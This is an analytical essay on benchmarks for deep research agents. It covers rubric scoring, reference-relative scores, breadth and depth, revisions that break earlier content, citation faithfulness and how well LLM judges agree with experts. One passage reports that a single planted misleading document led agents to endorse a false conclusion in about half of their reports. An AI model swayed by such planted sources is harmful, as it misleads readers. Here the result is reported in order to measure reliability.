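Du and colleagues found that judges tend to give uniformly high scores to reports they see alone. In RACE, the quality score of the first *DeepResearch Bench*, the judge therefore scores each report together with a reference report on the same task.

The judge first sets weights for comprehensiveness, insight, instruction following and readability. These depend on the task and are averages over several attempts. It then writes weighted criteria for each dimension and scores both reports on all of them. If S is a report's weighted total,

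RACE = 100 × S(report) / (S(report) + S(reference))

Two equally good reports therefore score 50. In the following invented case, each dimension has a single score out of 10:

| Dimension | Weight | Report | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.30 | 7 | 8 |
| Insight | 0.35 | 6 | 8 |
| Instruction following | 0.20 | 9 | 8 |
| Readability | 0.15 | 8 | 8 |
| Weighted total | | 7.2 | 8.0 |

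The report's RACE score is 100 × 7.2 / (7.2 + 8.0) = 47.4. Its total is 10% below the reference's, but its RACE score is only 2.6 points below 50, the score for a report that equals the reference. A perfect report with a total of 10 would score only 100 × 10 / 18 = 55.6 against the same reference.

Dividing a RACE score by 100 minus that score gives the ratio of the agent's total to the reference report's. In the 2025 results, OpenAI's agent scored 46.98 and Perplexity's scored 42.25, so their totals were roughly 89% and 73% of the reference's. These ratios are approximate because the published scores are averages over many tasks, but they show the difference between the agents better than the raw scores, which are less than five points apart.

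Google's agent came first with 48.88, but Du and colleagues chose the reference reports from that agent's output in April 2025. The score therefore mostly shows that the agent's reports were about as good as other reports it had written. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was also made by Google.

The task-specific weights seem to matter little. RACE agreed with experts on 71.3% of pairs of reports with the weights and 71.1% without them. Removing the reference lowered agreement to 66.6%, so comparing reports with the reference matters more than the weights.

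RACE can credit a valid but unexpected analysis if the judge counts it as insight, but the judge writes its criteria before reading the report. RACE does not score length separately. If a longer draft of the report in the table gained one point for comprehensiveness and lost one for readability, its score would rise from 47.4 to 47.9, because this task gives comprehensiveness twice the weight of readability.

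### How much one expert report leaves out

Several of these standards are based on a single text. Wang and colleagues measured what a single text leaves out, using 3,079 Chinese financial research reports. They sorted the reports into 99 types, such as studies of oil and gas producers, and used language models to extract the questions that recurred across the reports of each type. The median type had 30 reports.

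A typical report addressed only about 54% of the questions for its type. Three reports together covered 79%, and ten covered 96%. Financial reports may vary more than literature reviews do, but this is good reason to doubt that one expert's report can define a complete answer.

An agent's score and rank also depended on which report the evaluator chose. Wang and colleagues turned one report of each type into a task and scored ten agents on it. When they kept only the questions that the source report addressed, scores rose by an average of 10.5 points. About half of the rise came from having a shorter list with a larger share of common questions, which agents answer better. The agents' new ranking had a Kendall's tau of only 0.60 with their ranking on the full list, compared with 0.81 when the same number of questions was kept at random. The full list isn't necessarily the right standard for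 every task, however.

In RubricAtlas, each question has several required results, and each result has yes-or-no checkpoints. For an oil producer, one question is what advantage the company has over its rivals and whether it can last. The required results are a named advantage with figures, a comparison with named competitors, and the conditions that could preserve or end the advantage. A report that passes every checkpoint for the first result, none for the second and a third of the checkpoints for the last scores (1 + 0 + 0.33)/3, or 44%, on that question. Comparing the company with an industry average sets the second result to zero, because RubricAtlas requires a comparison with real competitors.

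Wang and colleagues ran ten models in the same research agent in October 2026 and used two judges. These are the scores out of 100 for six of them:

| Model | Judge: DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Judge: GPT-6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.5 | 50.6 |
| GLM-5.3 | 57.5 | 49.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 56.5 | 47.5 |
| Kimi-K3 | 50.5 | 43.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 49.9 | 43.6 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 49.4 | 42.2 |

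The judges' scores differed by 8 points on average, but they ranked the ten models similarly (Kendall's tau = 0.87). Claude's lead over GLM could be due to chance under either judge. The gap between the best seven models and the other three is much clearer.

### Longer reports score higher

Standards that give credit for what a report contains tend to favour long reports. In tests by Sharma and colleagues, longer reports from Google's and OpenAI's agents scored slightly better, with correlations between length and score of 0.20 to 0.28. Wang and colleagues also found this, and their figures imply that reports twice as long scored about 6 points higher with the DeepSeek judge and 4 points higher with GPT-6-luna. Both differences are larger than Claude's lead over GLM.

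To test whether the judges reward length itself or the extra content, Wang and colleagues lengthened 30 reports by 40%, using either text from an unrelated subject or duplicated paragraphs. Scores rose by at most 1.1 points on average, which could be due to chance. But removing the passages that answered one question cut the DeepSeek judge's score for that question from 0.64 to 0.21.

This suggests that judges mainly respond to content. But the test was too small to rule out an effect of under about 3 points. It also didn't include the padding an agent is most likely to add, which is vague sentences about the right subject rather than pasted text about a different one.

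### Breadth and depth

A report that touches on every major part of a subject can satisfy the same number of criteria as one that covers two parts in detail, so counting criteria hides a difference that readers may care about. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) scores breadth and depth separately.

The benchmark's tasks are built from Wikipedia. Following an article's links for up to three steps gives a tree of related subjects, and each task uses ten branches of this tree. Claude Opus 4.8 writes a question about the branches' common theme and turns each link in them into a criterion, which a report meets if it covers the relationship between the two linked subjects. The agents see only the question. The benchmark has 144 tasks, with an average of 306 criteria per task.

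Breadth gives every branch equal weight, and details further along a branch can partly make up for a missing link near its start. Depth gives more weight to the branches that the report develops best, and it reduces the credit for details when the links leading to them are missing. The overall score for a task is

overall = √(breadth × depth)

so a report with 20% breadth and 80% depth scores 40%, while one with 50% for both scores 50%.

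These are some of the October 2026 results, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge:

| Agent | Breadth | Depth | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.1% | 61.9% | 57.0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 49.1% | 53.7% | 51.0% |
| o3 Deep Research (OpenAI) | 45.8% | 54.3% | 49.5% |
| Qwen3.8 Max, searching a copy of Wikipedia | 46.6% | 50.4% | 47.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.1% | 54.0% | 47.8% |
| Sonar Deep Research (Perplexity) | 40.0% | 54.1% | 46.1% |
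| Qwen3.8 Max, searching the web | 31.1% | 44.1% | 36.5% |

All 16 agents in the test scored higher on depth than on breadth. The depth score favours each report's best branches, so this gap doesn't show that agents are better at depth. Comparing agents on a single score is more useful. Perplexity's agent, for example, matches GPT-5.6 Sol on depth but scores lower on breadth.

To check the scores, Huang and colleagues asked three experts to rate the breadth, depth and overall quality of 72 reports, which six agents wrote for 12 tasks. Within each task, the rank correlation (Spearman's) between the overall score and the experts' average rating was 0.83, compared with 0.60 for a simple count of satisfied criteria. The correlation was 0.78 for breadth and 0.81 for depth. Using the tree's structure therefore seems worthwhile, although the correlation for each task is based on only six reports.

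The standard is harder to defend, because nobody would expect a report to mention 306 particular relationships, and the question deliberately doesn't list them. A report that covers other important parts of the subject loses credit for the expected relationships it leaves out. Claude Opus 5's score of 57% therefore doesn't mean its reports lacked 43% of what a reader needed. Longer reports also have more chances to include the expected relationships, and no criterion penalises irrelevant text.

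Qwen scored 11 points higher when it searched a fixed copy of Wikipedia than when it searched the web. Huang and colleagues interpret this as a difference in how the two versions explore a subject. A simpler explanation is that the criteria also come from Wikipedia, so an agent that searches only Wikipedia is more likely to find the expected relationships.

The model that builds the benchmark may also affect the results. Claude wrote the questions and criteria, and a newer Claude ranked first. Huang and colleagues rebuilt ten tasks with Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and tested four agents on them. Claude Opus 5 still had the highest average score, but its lead over Grok 4.5 shrank from 5.6 points to 2.6. Its average rank among the four went from 1.2 to 1.8, close to Grok's 1.9.

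### Outdated facts and faulty reasoning

A fixed rubric can also go out of date. If a criterion only requires a report to give the deadline for selling TikTok's American business, a report with last year's deadline passes. *DREAM* (Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues, 2026) has an agent research the question before it writes the criteria. For the TikTok question, the agent wrote a criterion that required the report to give the deadline as 23 January 2026.

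DREAM tested its method on 20 questions whose answers change quickly. For each question, it generated one report with current information from December 2025 and two that simulated knowledge ending in January 2025 and January 2024. DREAM's coverage score was 79.4 for the current reports, 44.8 for the January 2025 reports and 22.3 for the January 2024 reports. RACE's comprehensiveness score stayed at 50.0 when the information was almost a year old. This is a serious weakness in RACE for fast-moving subjects. DREAM's drawback is that its criteria change with the date of the search, so scores from different months are comparable only if the evaluator saves and reuses the criteria.

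DREAM also tests reasoning. The agent writes questions about the report's argument, each with a plan for checking the answer against outside sources. A second agent with search tools carries out the plan. In a test on ten questions, Ben Avraham and colleagues compared sound reports with equally fluent ones that contained deliberate flaws, such as circular arguments. The flaws lowered DREAM's reasoning score by about 40% and the RACE score by about 9%.

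That comparison exaggerates the difference, because RACE compresses its scores. If a report starts at 50, a fall of 9% in its RACE score means its underlying total fell by about 17%. DREAM was still more sensitive, and RACE scored several of the flawed reports above the sound ones.

Deliberate flaws are probably easier to find than ordinary ones. Wang and colleagues had their two judges, working without search tools, look for ten kinds of faulty argument in the agents' real reports. The median kappa between the judges was 0.16, against 0.71 for their content checkpoints. For one fault, ignoring a source's qualifications, the first judge flagged 341 questions and the second flagged 25, with only 8 in common. Wang and colleagues sensibly keep these results out of the overall score. Current judges seem much better at recognising that a report contains analysis than at deciding whether the analysis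 is sound.

### Comparing agents' reports with each other

Criteria fixed in advance work poorly when two good reports answer a question differently. Asked about Japan's market for elderly consumers, one agent may forecast total spending and another may describe the needs of different groups. To handle such cases, *CompareDR* (November 2026) has a judge score each report alone on whether it meets the task's requirements, then compare pairs of reports on reasoning, synthesis and most aspects of readability. The judge assesses evidence both ways.

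Language models drafted the 1,099 criteria, many from the rubrics of earlier benchmarks, and people revised them. The comparison criteria set out what to compare but don't require a particular analysis, so a report with an unexpected approach can win if it contributes more to the answer. The judge also compares each pair of reports twice, in opposite orders, because judges can favour a report for its position.

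The total score gives 30% each to meeting the requirements and to evidence, and 20% each to insight and readability. Insight, which combines reasoning and synthesis, therefore counts no more than readability. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, ChatGPT Deep Research running on GPT-6 scored 93.1 out of 100 for meeting the requirements. That leaves little room for better agents to score higher on this part, so the comparisons may become more important.

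The evaluator matched people's overall preferences on 69 of 80 pairs of reports, or 86% (95% confidence interval about 77% to 92%). In a separate test, it classified 119 edits by whether they had made a report better, worse or neither. Its macro-F1 was 64.2%, compared with 37.8% for a method that only scored reports one at a time. Comparing reports seems to be a better way to detect small changes in quality.

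Comparing reports in pairs also takes more work, since nine agents and 40 tasks produce 1,440 pairs, each judged in both orders. Because the comparison scores measure how a report does against the others on the same task, adding a tenth agent could change the scores of the other nine even if their reports stayed the same.

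## How the scores pull against each other, and what revision does to them

The scores for actions, citations and quality do not always rise together. When Balepur and colleagues ran MyScholarQA on three different language models, the one that carried out the most actions supported the smallest share of its claims:

| Underlying model | Action adherence | Coverage | Relevance | Citation precision | Citation recall |
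|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 92.1% | 91.1% | 97.0% | 85.6% | 61.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.1% | 90.1% | 91.7% | 91.8% | 80.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.3% | 87.0% | 98.9% | 95.3% | 84.6% |

In GPT-4.1's reports, 38% of the claims lacked sufficient support, compared with 15% in Gemini's. A reader would notice that difference, though Balepur and colleagues describe the three models' scores as similar. Claude's scores are identical to those in the earlier test with four actions per report, so the other two models probably received four actions as well.

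### Possible reasons for GPT-4.1's low citation recall

Carrying out actions might itself reduce support, because an action such as "explain concepts with analogies" adds text that no paper contains. But when the list grew from 4 to 30 actions, Claude carried out many more of them and citation recall stayed between 80.6% and 81.6%. This counts against the explanation, though GPT-4.1 might respond differently.

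Other systems show no consistent trade-off either. Among the five systems that wrote 291 reports each, the system with higher adherence also had higher citation recall in seven of the ten pairs. OpenAI's agent, which wrote only ten reports, had the highest adherence (93.8%) but a citation recall of 56.7%. With it included, the two scores agree on the order of eight of 15 pairs, about what chance would produce. Hirsch and colleagues' repairs to AI-Q also seemed to raise citation recall without lowering overall quality.

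A more promising explanation is that GPT-4.1 wrote more from memory, which ScholarQA's prompts allow. Writing from memory lets a model carry out actions that the search results don't cover, but the claims it adds have no source. Singh and colleagues saw a similar pattern in 2025 when they replaced Claude 3.5 with Claude 3.7 in ScholarQA. The score on expert-written rubrics rose from 52.6 to 58.0, while the citation score fell from 52.1 to 48.1. Singh and colleagues did not report how much either model wrote from memory.

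GPT-4.1 may also have used sources without citing them. Its citation precision is only 6 points below Claude's, while its recall is 19 points below, so irrelevant citations are not the main problem. Dividing recall by precision suggests that roughly 72% of GPT-4.1's claims have a citation, compared with 88% of Claude's and 89% of Gemini's. But only precision counts partial support, so GPT-4.1 could instead have cited nearly everything and often gone slightly beyond its sources.

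The judge could be partly responsible, because Gemini 2.5 Flash judged all the reports, including its own. Favouring its own writing could explain Gemini's high citation scores, but not its last place on adherence and coverage or the gap between GPT-4.1 and Claude.

The published scores don't distinguish between writing from memory, omitting citations and going beyond the sources. GPT-4.1 may also have written longer reports, with more room for both actions and uncited claims. Counting the words, the uncited claims and the passages labelled "LLM Memory" in each model's reports would narrow down the possible explanations considerably.

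### What a revision changes besides the request

A user can ask an agent to fix a weak report, but the revision may damage parts that were good. Chen and colleagues tested this in January 2026 with five agents and 266 questions that had expert-written rubrics. After scoring each first report, they gave the agent one of three kinds of feedback:

- Content feedback asked for something that the rubric required and the report lacked. A language model turned the unmet criterion into an informal request.
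- Format feedback asked for a change in presentation, such as bullet points or a summary at the top. A language model adapted it from 21 requests that two of the researchers had written.
- Self-reflection feedback only asked the agent to reflect on its report and revise it.

They then measured how often the agent made the requested change and how much of the earlier content got worse:

break rate = criteria whose score fell / criteria that the earlier report at least partly met

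These are the results after one content request, averaged over the three sets of questions. The last two columns are changes in percentage points:

| Agent | Requested change made | Break rate | Coverage | Citation faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research (o4-mini) | 93.6% | 29.7% | −5.9 | −14.5 |
| Sonar Deep Research (Perplexity) | 92.6% | 34.3% | −10.1 | −19.5 |
| LangChain Open Deep Research | 93.0% | 38.6% | −8.5 | −6.9 |
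| Tongyi Deep Research (Alibaba) | 90.2% | 31.5% | −5.0 | not scored |
| DR Tulu | 90.3% | 23.5% | +0.3 | −4.8 |

The agents made over 90% of the requested changes, yet coverage usually fell. Suppose a report meets 12 of 20 criteria. One successful request adds a criterion, but a break rate of 31% affects almost four of the original 12. Even if each of those loses only half its credit, the report's score falls.

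Format feedback is the clearest test, because it asks for no change in content. The break rate still averaged 21%, and average coverage fell for all five agents. One request for more varied sentence lengths led an agent to drop a paragraph that the rubric required.

An inconsistent judge could produce some of this apparent damage. Two of the researchers checked 30 broken criteria in the reports before and after revision and agreed with 95.8% of the judge's verdicts, so most of the damage seems real.

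Citations also got worse. After one content request, the average number of supported claims in a report from OpenAI's agent fell from 20.6 to 11.4, while the total number of claims fell only from 64.0 to 55.5. Perplexity's agent did worst when asked to reflect. 68% of its revised reports had no citations, and its average faithfulness fell from 74.5% to 13.2%. If the reports without citations counted as zero, the others averaged about 41%, still below the original 74.5%, so missing citations explain only part of the fall.

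After reflection, LangChain's agent made about 11 more claims per report, but the number of supported claims rose by only 1.7. Both of its citation percentages fell despite this small gain.

Further rounds of revision undid some of the earlier changes. By the fourth version, Perplexity's reports met only 66% of the requests made so far. Combining several requests in one message raised coverage more and lowered break rates.

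Chen and colleagues tried two remedies on 75 of the questions. One turned the request into a step-by-step edit plan, and the other gave the revision to a separate, small model with web search. These are the results for content requests, again with changes in points:

| Agent and method | Break rate | Coverage | Citation faithfulness | Claim groundedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, plain request | 29.6% | −3.7 | −22.2 | −13.9 |
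| OpenAI, edit plan | 16.1% | +2.2 | −26.3 | −13.8 |
| OpenAI, separate reviser | 10.7% | +5.1 | −30.4 | −9.4 |
| DR Tulu, plain request | 25.6% | +0.6 | −4.1 | −4.0 |
| DR Tulu, edit plan | 14.1% | +3.4 | +1.3 | +0.9 |
| DR Tulu, separate reviser | 9.5% | +5.8 | −8.4 | −11.3 |

The separate reviser gave both agents their best coverage and their worst citation faithfulness, so a developer who looked only at coverage would choose that reviser. The edit plan improved all four of DR Tulu's scores, which suggests the conflict between scores is avoidable. Chen and colleagues conclude that reliable revision will probably require changes to how developers train or build agents. One such change, which they did not test, would be to use a program that lets the model rewrite only the relevant sections and copies the rest unchanged.

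### Advice about the research

In *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback* (June 2026), Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues gave agents advice about their research instead of asking for particular content. A language model looked at which rubric criteria a report had met and failed, and inferred where the research fell short. It then suggested two or three themes to investigate and the kinds of evidence to look for. For example, it told an agent analysing the exchange operator CME Group to use quarterly filings instead of annual totals.

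They ran three models in LangChain's agent on 50 tasks, with these scores out of 100:

| Model | First report | After self-reflection | After one round of advice | After two rounds | Met criteria lost in round two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 37.8 | 40.2 | 53.1 | 54.5 | 18.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 44.8 | 44.9 | 56.2 | 51.2 | 23.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 57.2 | 56.7 | 65.4 | 69.4 | 9.0% |

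The first round of advice helped all three models. But the advice came from the same rubric that produced the scores, so a user without a rubric would probably get a smaller gain.

Both studies found that agents lose good material when they revise. In the second round of advice, GPT-4.1 met 219 criteria it had previously missed but stopped meeting 281 it had previously met. Both studies also found that self-reflection helps little. In tests of nearly the same system, LangChain's agent with GPT-4.1-mini as its main model, reflection raised the overall score by 2.4 points in the June study and coverage by 3.6 points in the January study.

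Citation quality rose by 5 to 10 points after the first round of advice, but faithfulness mostly fell in the January study. The two scores measure different things. Sabharwal and colleagues used rubric criteria to judge whether claims rest on appropriate sources, while Chen and colleagues fetched the cited pages and checked the claims against them. An agent could therefore switch from news articles to official filings and still misreport them.

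Sabharwal and colleagues attribute the losses to complete rewriting, since LangChain's agent writes a new report each time. Between the second and third versions, GPT-4.1 kept 27% of its cited web addresses and under 2% of its five-word sequences. DeepSeek kept 54% of its addresses and 27% of its sequences, and lost far fewer criteria. This comparison covers only three models, but the first revision also suggests that the losses come from rewriting, whatever the feedback. In that revision, the models lost 13–16% of met criteria after self-reflection and 13–17% after advice. A second report written without any feedback would be a useful control, because two independent reports on the same question will also meet different criteria.

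Sabharwal and colleagues also found that the second round mainly helped weak reports. For GPT-4.1, the reports that improved had averaged 44.7 before that round, while those that got worse had averaged 66.2. They attribute this to weak reports having more room to improve. Chance would produce a similar pattern, because a report with an unluckily low score tends to score higher the next time. Either way, it makes sense to keep the earlier version and check what the new one has dropped.

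### Separate limits on faithfulness and coverage

Faithfulness and coverage can also have different causes within a single draft. In July 2026, Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, studied them in an agent that used a fixed 4-billion-parameter model, small enough for a laptop. The agent wrote cited briefs on the subjects of 63 recent papers, and the works that each paper cited served as the expected sources. Chaganti varied how much of each source the model saw and whether it received the search results or the expected papers themselves:

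| Papers supplied | Characters shown per paper | Cited claims supported | Expected papers cited | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search results | 400 | 44.6% | 40.3% | 0.179 |
| Search results | 1,500 | 58.1% | 39.6% | 0.222 |
| Expected papers | 400 | 36.7% | 62.5% | 0.225 |
| Expected papers | 1,500 | 58.0% | 60.4% | 0.328 |

Showing more text raised faithfulness to about 58% with either set of papers. Four hundred characters is only about 60 words, so part of the gain probably came from showing the rest of the abstract. A second automatic judge matched only 75% of the individual verdicts on support, but its scores showed the same improvement.

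The extra text did not help the agent cite more of the expected papers. The search had found only 43% of them, and the model already cited over 90% of those. Chaganti calls the share of expected papers that are cited "citation recall", although it doesn't measure whether sources support the claims.

The combined score, "trustworthy coverage", multiplies the two shares for each brief:

trustworthy coverage = share of cited claims supported × share of expected papers cited

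A developer can use the product of the two scores to decide what to improve. With search results and 1,500 characters, perfect faithfulness would raise the product to about 0.40 at most, while citing every expected paper at the current faithfulness would raise it to about 0.58.

Chaganti concludes that the amount of text limits faithfulness and that retrieval limits coverage. This is a useful approximation, but the two limits aren't fully separate. With search results, more text raised the combined score by about a quarter. The writing step also limits coverage, since the model cited only about 60% of the expected papers even when it received all of them.

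In a separate test with shorter briefs, removing unsupported claims from finished drafts raised faithfulness from 43.7% to 68.9% but cut the share of expected papers cited from 38.5% to 26.7%. The score combining the two rose only from 0.168 to 0.184.

### Supported claims can be false

A report can be perfectly faithful to its sources and still be wrong, because a source can be wrong. If a paper reports that a treatment halves relapses and later trials find no effect, a report that repeats the original result still gets full marks for support. A report that gives the later result but cites the original paper fails the check for support, although its claim is closer to the truth.

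Human checks can have the same limit. Hirsch and colleagues, for example, told their annotators they did not need to open the web sources.

Research agents often fail to reject false sources. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that adding one misleading document to the available material raised the share of reports endorsing its false conclusion from 0% to 54.7% on average. Such a report could still have perfect citation recall.

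*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends that a literature synthesis separate independently reproduced results from findings that only one laboratory supports, and point out conflicting evidence. It also argues that the independence of the evidence matters more than the number of citations. An evaluator could check a report for this by counting the independent studies behind each main conclusion, treating five papers that analyse the same dataset as one, and looking for studies that contradict the conclusion.

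### Two reports with the same average

Bragg and colleagues calculate the overall score in ScholarQA-CS2 as the plain average of four measures. Two very different reports can get the same result:

| Measure | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|
| Citation recall | 95% | 50% |
| Citation precision | 95% | 90% |
| Relevance | 90% | 90% |
| Coverage | 40% | 90% |
| Average | 80% | 80% |

Report A is well supported but covers less than half of what it should. Report B covers almost everything, but half of its claims lack full support from its sources. A is better for someone who needs statements to quote, while B may be better for someone who wants an overview of what to read next. The geometric means, 75% and 78%, are hardly more informative.

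The average also depends on which scores it includes. If A carried out four of eight actions and B carried out all eight, adding action adherence would change the averages to 74% for A and 84% for B. B would seem clearly better, although its claims would be no better supported than before.

Averaging can hide large gaps in real scores too. In the MyScholarQA comparison, GPT-4.1's citation recall was 19 points below Claude's, but their averages across all five scores differed by only about 2 points.

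Averages are still useful for ranking reports. When experts clearly preferred one of two reports, the combined ScholarQA-CS2 score agreed with them 68.1% of the time, compared with 38.7–63.5% for the individual measures. An evaluator can publish the average alongside the separate scores and set a minimum for citation recall, so that high coverage cannot make up for unsupported claims.

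## How well the scores agree with expert judgement

In March 2026, Hwang and colleagues tested whether ScholarQA-CS2's scores agree with experts' judgements of the reports. Of the twelve benchmarks they listed, ScholarQA-CS2 is the only one whose validation had people judge every measure separately. The researchers work at Ai2, which also built the benchmark and one of the systems in the test, but they hired the experts through a freelance platform and gave all the reports the same format.

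### Three settings

In each setting, experts ranked reports in sets of three, with ties allowed, so each ranking yields three pairs of reports.

| | Random questions | Near-experts | Deep experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the questions | assigned at random from the benchmark | experts picked benchmark questions close to their field | experts wrote questions about their own research |
| Experts | 5 | 4 | 5 |
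| Questions | 200 | 20 | 25 |
| Pairs of reports | 600 | 60 | 75 |
| What the experts judged | overall preference | each measure, then preference | each measure, then preference |

The benchmark's scores are averages, so two reports rarely get exactly the same score. Hwang and colleagues therefore counted two scores as tied when the difference between them was below a threshold. They set the threshold so that the benchmark produced ties about as often as the experts did.

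Two experts judged each random question. They gave the same verdict on 55.0% of pairs, and the benchmark's overall score matched an expert's verdict on 51.6%. There are three possible verdicts, so if an expert and a judge each called 20% of pairs ties and otherwise guessed, they would agree on only 0.2² + 2 × 0.4² = 36% of pairs. The overall score therefore carries information about what experts prefer.

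The experts may also have disagreed less sharply than the 55.0% suggests. Hwang and colleagues report 82.9%, which is too high to come from giving half credit when only one expert called a tie. Full credit would produce that figure if 28% of pairs were such ties, and the experts would then have preferred opposite reports on only 17% of pairs.

A very good judge should agree with experts more often than they agree with each other, so the judge's 51.6% agreement with experts being close to the experts' 55.0% agreement with each other is not enough to conclude that the judge is nearly as good as an expert. For example, suppose there are no ties and each expert independently gives the majority view on 70% of pairs. Two experts then agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of pairs, while a judge that always gave the majority view would match each expert on 70%.

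*The Alien Space of Science* (2026) shows almost exactly this pattern for reports written by automated research systems. Experts agreed with each other 58% of the time, and GPT-5.5 agreed with individual experts 68% of the time. The test used only ten pairs of reports, so the 95% confidence interval for the 68% is wide, from 54% to 80%. The ScholarQA-CS2 judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed with experts slightly less often than they agreed with each other, so it had room to improve.

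Using a different judge model did not raise agreement with the experts much. When Hwang and colleagues repeated the scoring with other models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, all from 2025, agreement stayed between 51.5% and 57.1%. In *InsightPro* (2026), where experts and models scored research ideas, stronger models agreed more closely with the experts. The correlation with experts was 0.43 for Qwen3.8-27B and 0.59 for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 0.57 between experts. Current models may therefore agree more closely with experts on reports too, though scoring a short idea is a different task.

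### A correct ranking from unreliable verdicts

A benchmark can rank systems correctly even if many of its verdicts on single reports are wrong. Suppose systems A, B and C each answer 100 questions, and a judge matches the expert on 65% of pairs, making its errors at random:

| Pair | Expert prefers the first system | Judge agrees with those verdicts | Judge wrongly prefers the first system | Judge prefers the first system in total |
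|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 60 | 39 | 14 | 53 |
| B and C | 60 | 39 | 14 | 53 |
| A and C | 80 | 52 | 7 | 59 |

The judge ranks the systems in the same order as the expert (A, B, C), so Kendall's tau between the two rankings is 1. But 105 of the judge's 300 verdicts are wrong. Errors in one direction largely cancel errors in the other, though they also shrink the gaps between systems. A's lead over B falls from 20 questions by the expert's verdicts to 6 by the judge's.

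A lead of 6 isn't reliable with 100 questions, because the numbers in the table are averages and random variation would put B ahead of A a little under a quarter of the time. With 1,000 questions, this would happen only about 2% of the time. Adding questions makes the ranking more reliable, but a user comparing two particular reports still has a 35% chance of getting the wrong answer about which is better.

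Averaging doesn't remove errors that consistently favour one system. These are the final rankings in the ScholarQA-CS2 test:

| System | Experts' rank | Benchmark's rank |
|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA | 1 | 1 |
| A small model trained on ScholarQA's questions and answers | 2 | 3 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 3 | 5 |
| STORM | 4 | 4 |
| Elicit, a commercial research assistant | 5 | 2 |
| Perplexity | 6 | 6 |

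The benchmark's ranking and the experts' ranking disagree on four of the 15 pairs of systems, and three of those pairs include Elicit. This gives a Kendall's tau of 0.47. Hwang and colleagues report 0.40, perhaps because they averaged separate results for the benchmark's two sets of questions. With only six systems, about one in seven random orderings would match the experts' ranking at least as well as the benchmark's did.

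Without Elicit, the reported correlation rises to 0.70. It reached 1.00 when Hwang and colleagues also kept only the pairs on which the experts agreed. They suspect that their reformatting made Elicit's reports look worse than they do on its website, which would explain part of the disagreement. But they noticed the problem after seeing the results, so the figure that includes Elicit is safer to quote.

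Removing the pairs on which experts disagreed raised the correlation for single reports only from 0.25 to 0.36, so the judge is still not reliable for them.

### Generous judges

An expert's overall preference is a poor test of a single measure, because the expert may prefer a report with worse citations for other reasons. For example, the benchmark's coverage scores matched near-experts' overall preferences on 25.0% of pairs, but matched their ratings of coverage on 58.3%.

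The citation scores needed a further test because the experts had chosen their own claims to check, while the LLM judge had extracted a different set. Hwang and colleagues gave 80 of the claims, with the cited excerpts, to 15 researchers in AI and language processing. The researchers agreed with the judge on 69% of decisions about full support (citation recall) and 75% of decisions about single citations (citation precision). Without Elicit's claims, which confused many of them, agreement rose to 75% and 81%.

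In 85% of the disagreements about full support, the judge accepted a claim that the researcher rejected. If the judge and the researchers disagreed on 31% of claims, the judge was too lenient on about 26% and too strict on about 5%, which would make its citation recall about 22 points higher than theirs. A published recall of 80% might therefore be below 60% by the researchers' judgement.

That estimate rests on 80 claims, and the 95% confidence interval for the 69% is roughly 58% to 78%. The researchers could also have been too strict. In the TREC test described earlier, people were stricter than GPT-4o, but another person who reviewed the disagreements sided with GPT-4o more often. Still, if this judge is equally lenient with all systems, its citation recall scores are better for comparing them than for estimating what share of claims readers can trust.

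Judges can be generous about overall quality too. Huang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety*, had eleven doctoral students and an LLM judge rate 30 reports from 1 to 5:

| | LLM judge | People | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 4.73 | 4.48 | 0.25 |
| Credibility | 3.73 | 3.33 | 0.40 |
| Safety | 4.97 | 4.56 | 0.41 |
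| Depth | 4.52 | 3.96 | 0.56 |
| Breadth | 4.43 | 3.88 | 0.55 |
| Overall | 4.48 | 4.04 | 0.43 |

(The last difference comes from unrounded means.) The difference varied and was largest for depth and breadth, where a reader might most want help. A constant difference of 0.43 would not have affected a ranking. The paper concludes that the judge is reasonably aligned with people, but it gives only means and standard deviations, which would be the same if the judge had ranked the 30 reports in the opposite order to the students.

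Two cases in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) suggest that LLM judges overrate breadth and depth because a judge that doesn't know the subject can't tell when a thorough report has answered a different question. In the first case, a user asked how to simulate an electric field around a molecule whose orientation is uncertain. The report ran to about 12,000 tokens and covered the simulation software at length, but it had only a few sentences on the uncertain orientation. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. In the second case, the report described the wrong streaming technology. Qwen3-Max confused it with the correct one and gave the report 8.85, while the human score was 5.37.

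### Near-experts and deep experts

One might expect the judge to agree best with the people who know the subject best. Hwang and colleagues found the opposite and concluded that an LLM judge resembles a near-expert more than a deep expert. These are the results for single reports, where each row compares the benchmark's score with the experts' own judgement of the same thing:

| What the experts judged | Near-experts: agreement | Near-experts: tau-b | Deep experts: agreement | Deep experts: tau-b |
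|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | 65.0% | 0.50 | 57.3% | 0.25 |
| Average of the four measures | 66.7% | 0.42 | 58.7% | 0.33 |
| Relevance | 43.3% | 0.26 | 54.7% | 0.23 |
| Coverage | 58.3% | 0.49 | 60.0% | 0.21 |
| Citation precision | 50.0% | 0.32 | 50.7% | 0.27 |
| Citation recall | 63.3% | 0.59 | 53.3% | 0.43 |

The explanation is plausible because someone who has worked on a question for years may know that a cited experiment was flawed, or may expect much stronger support for a claim than the judge requires. All six correlations in the table are lower for deep experts.

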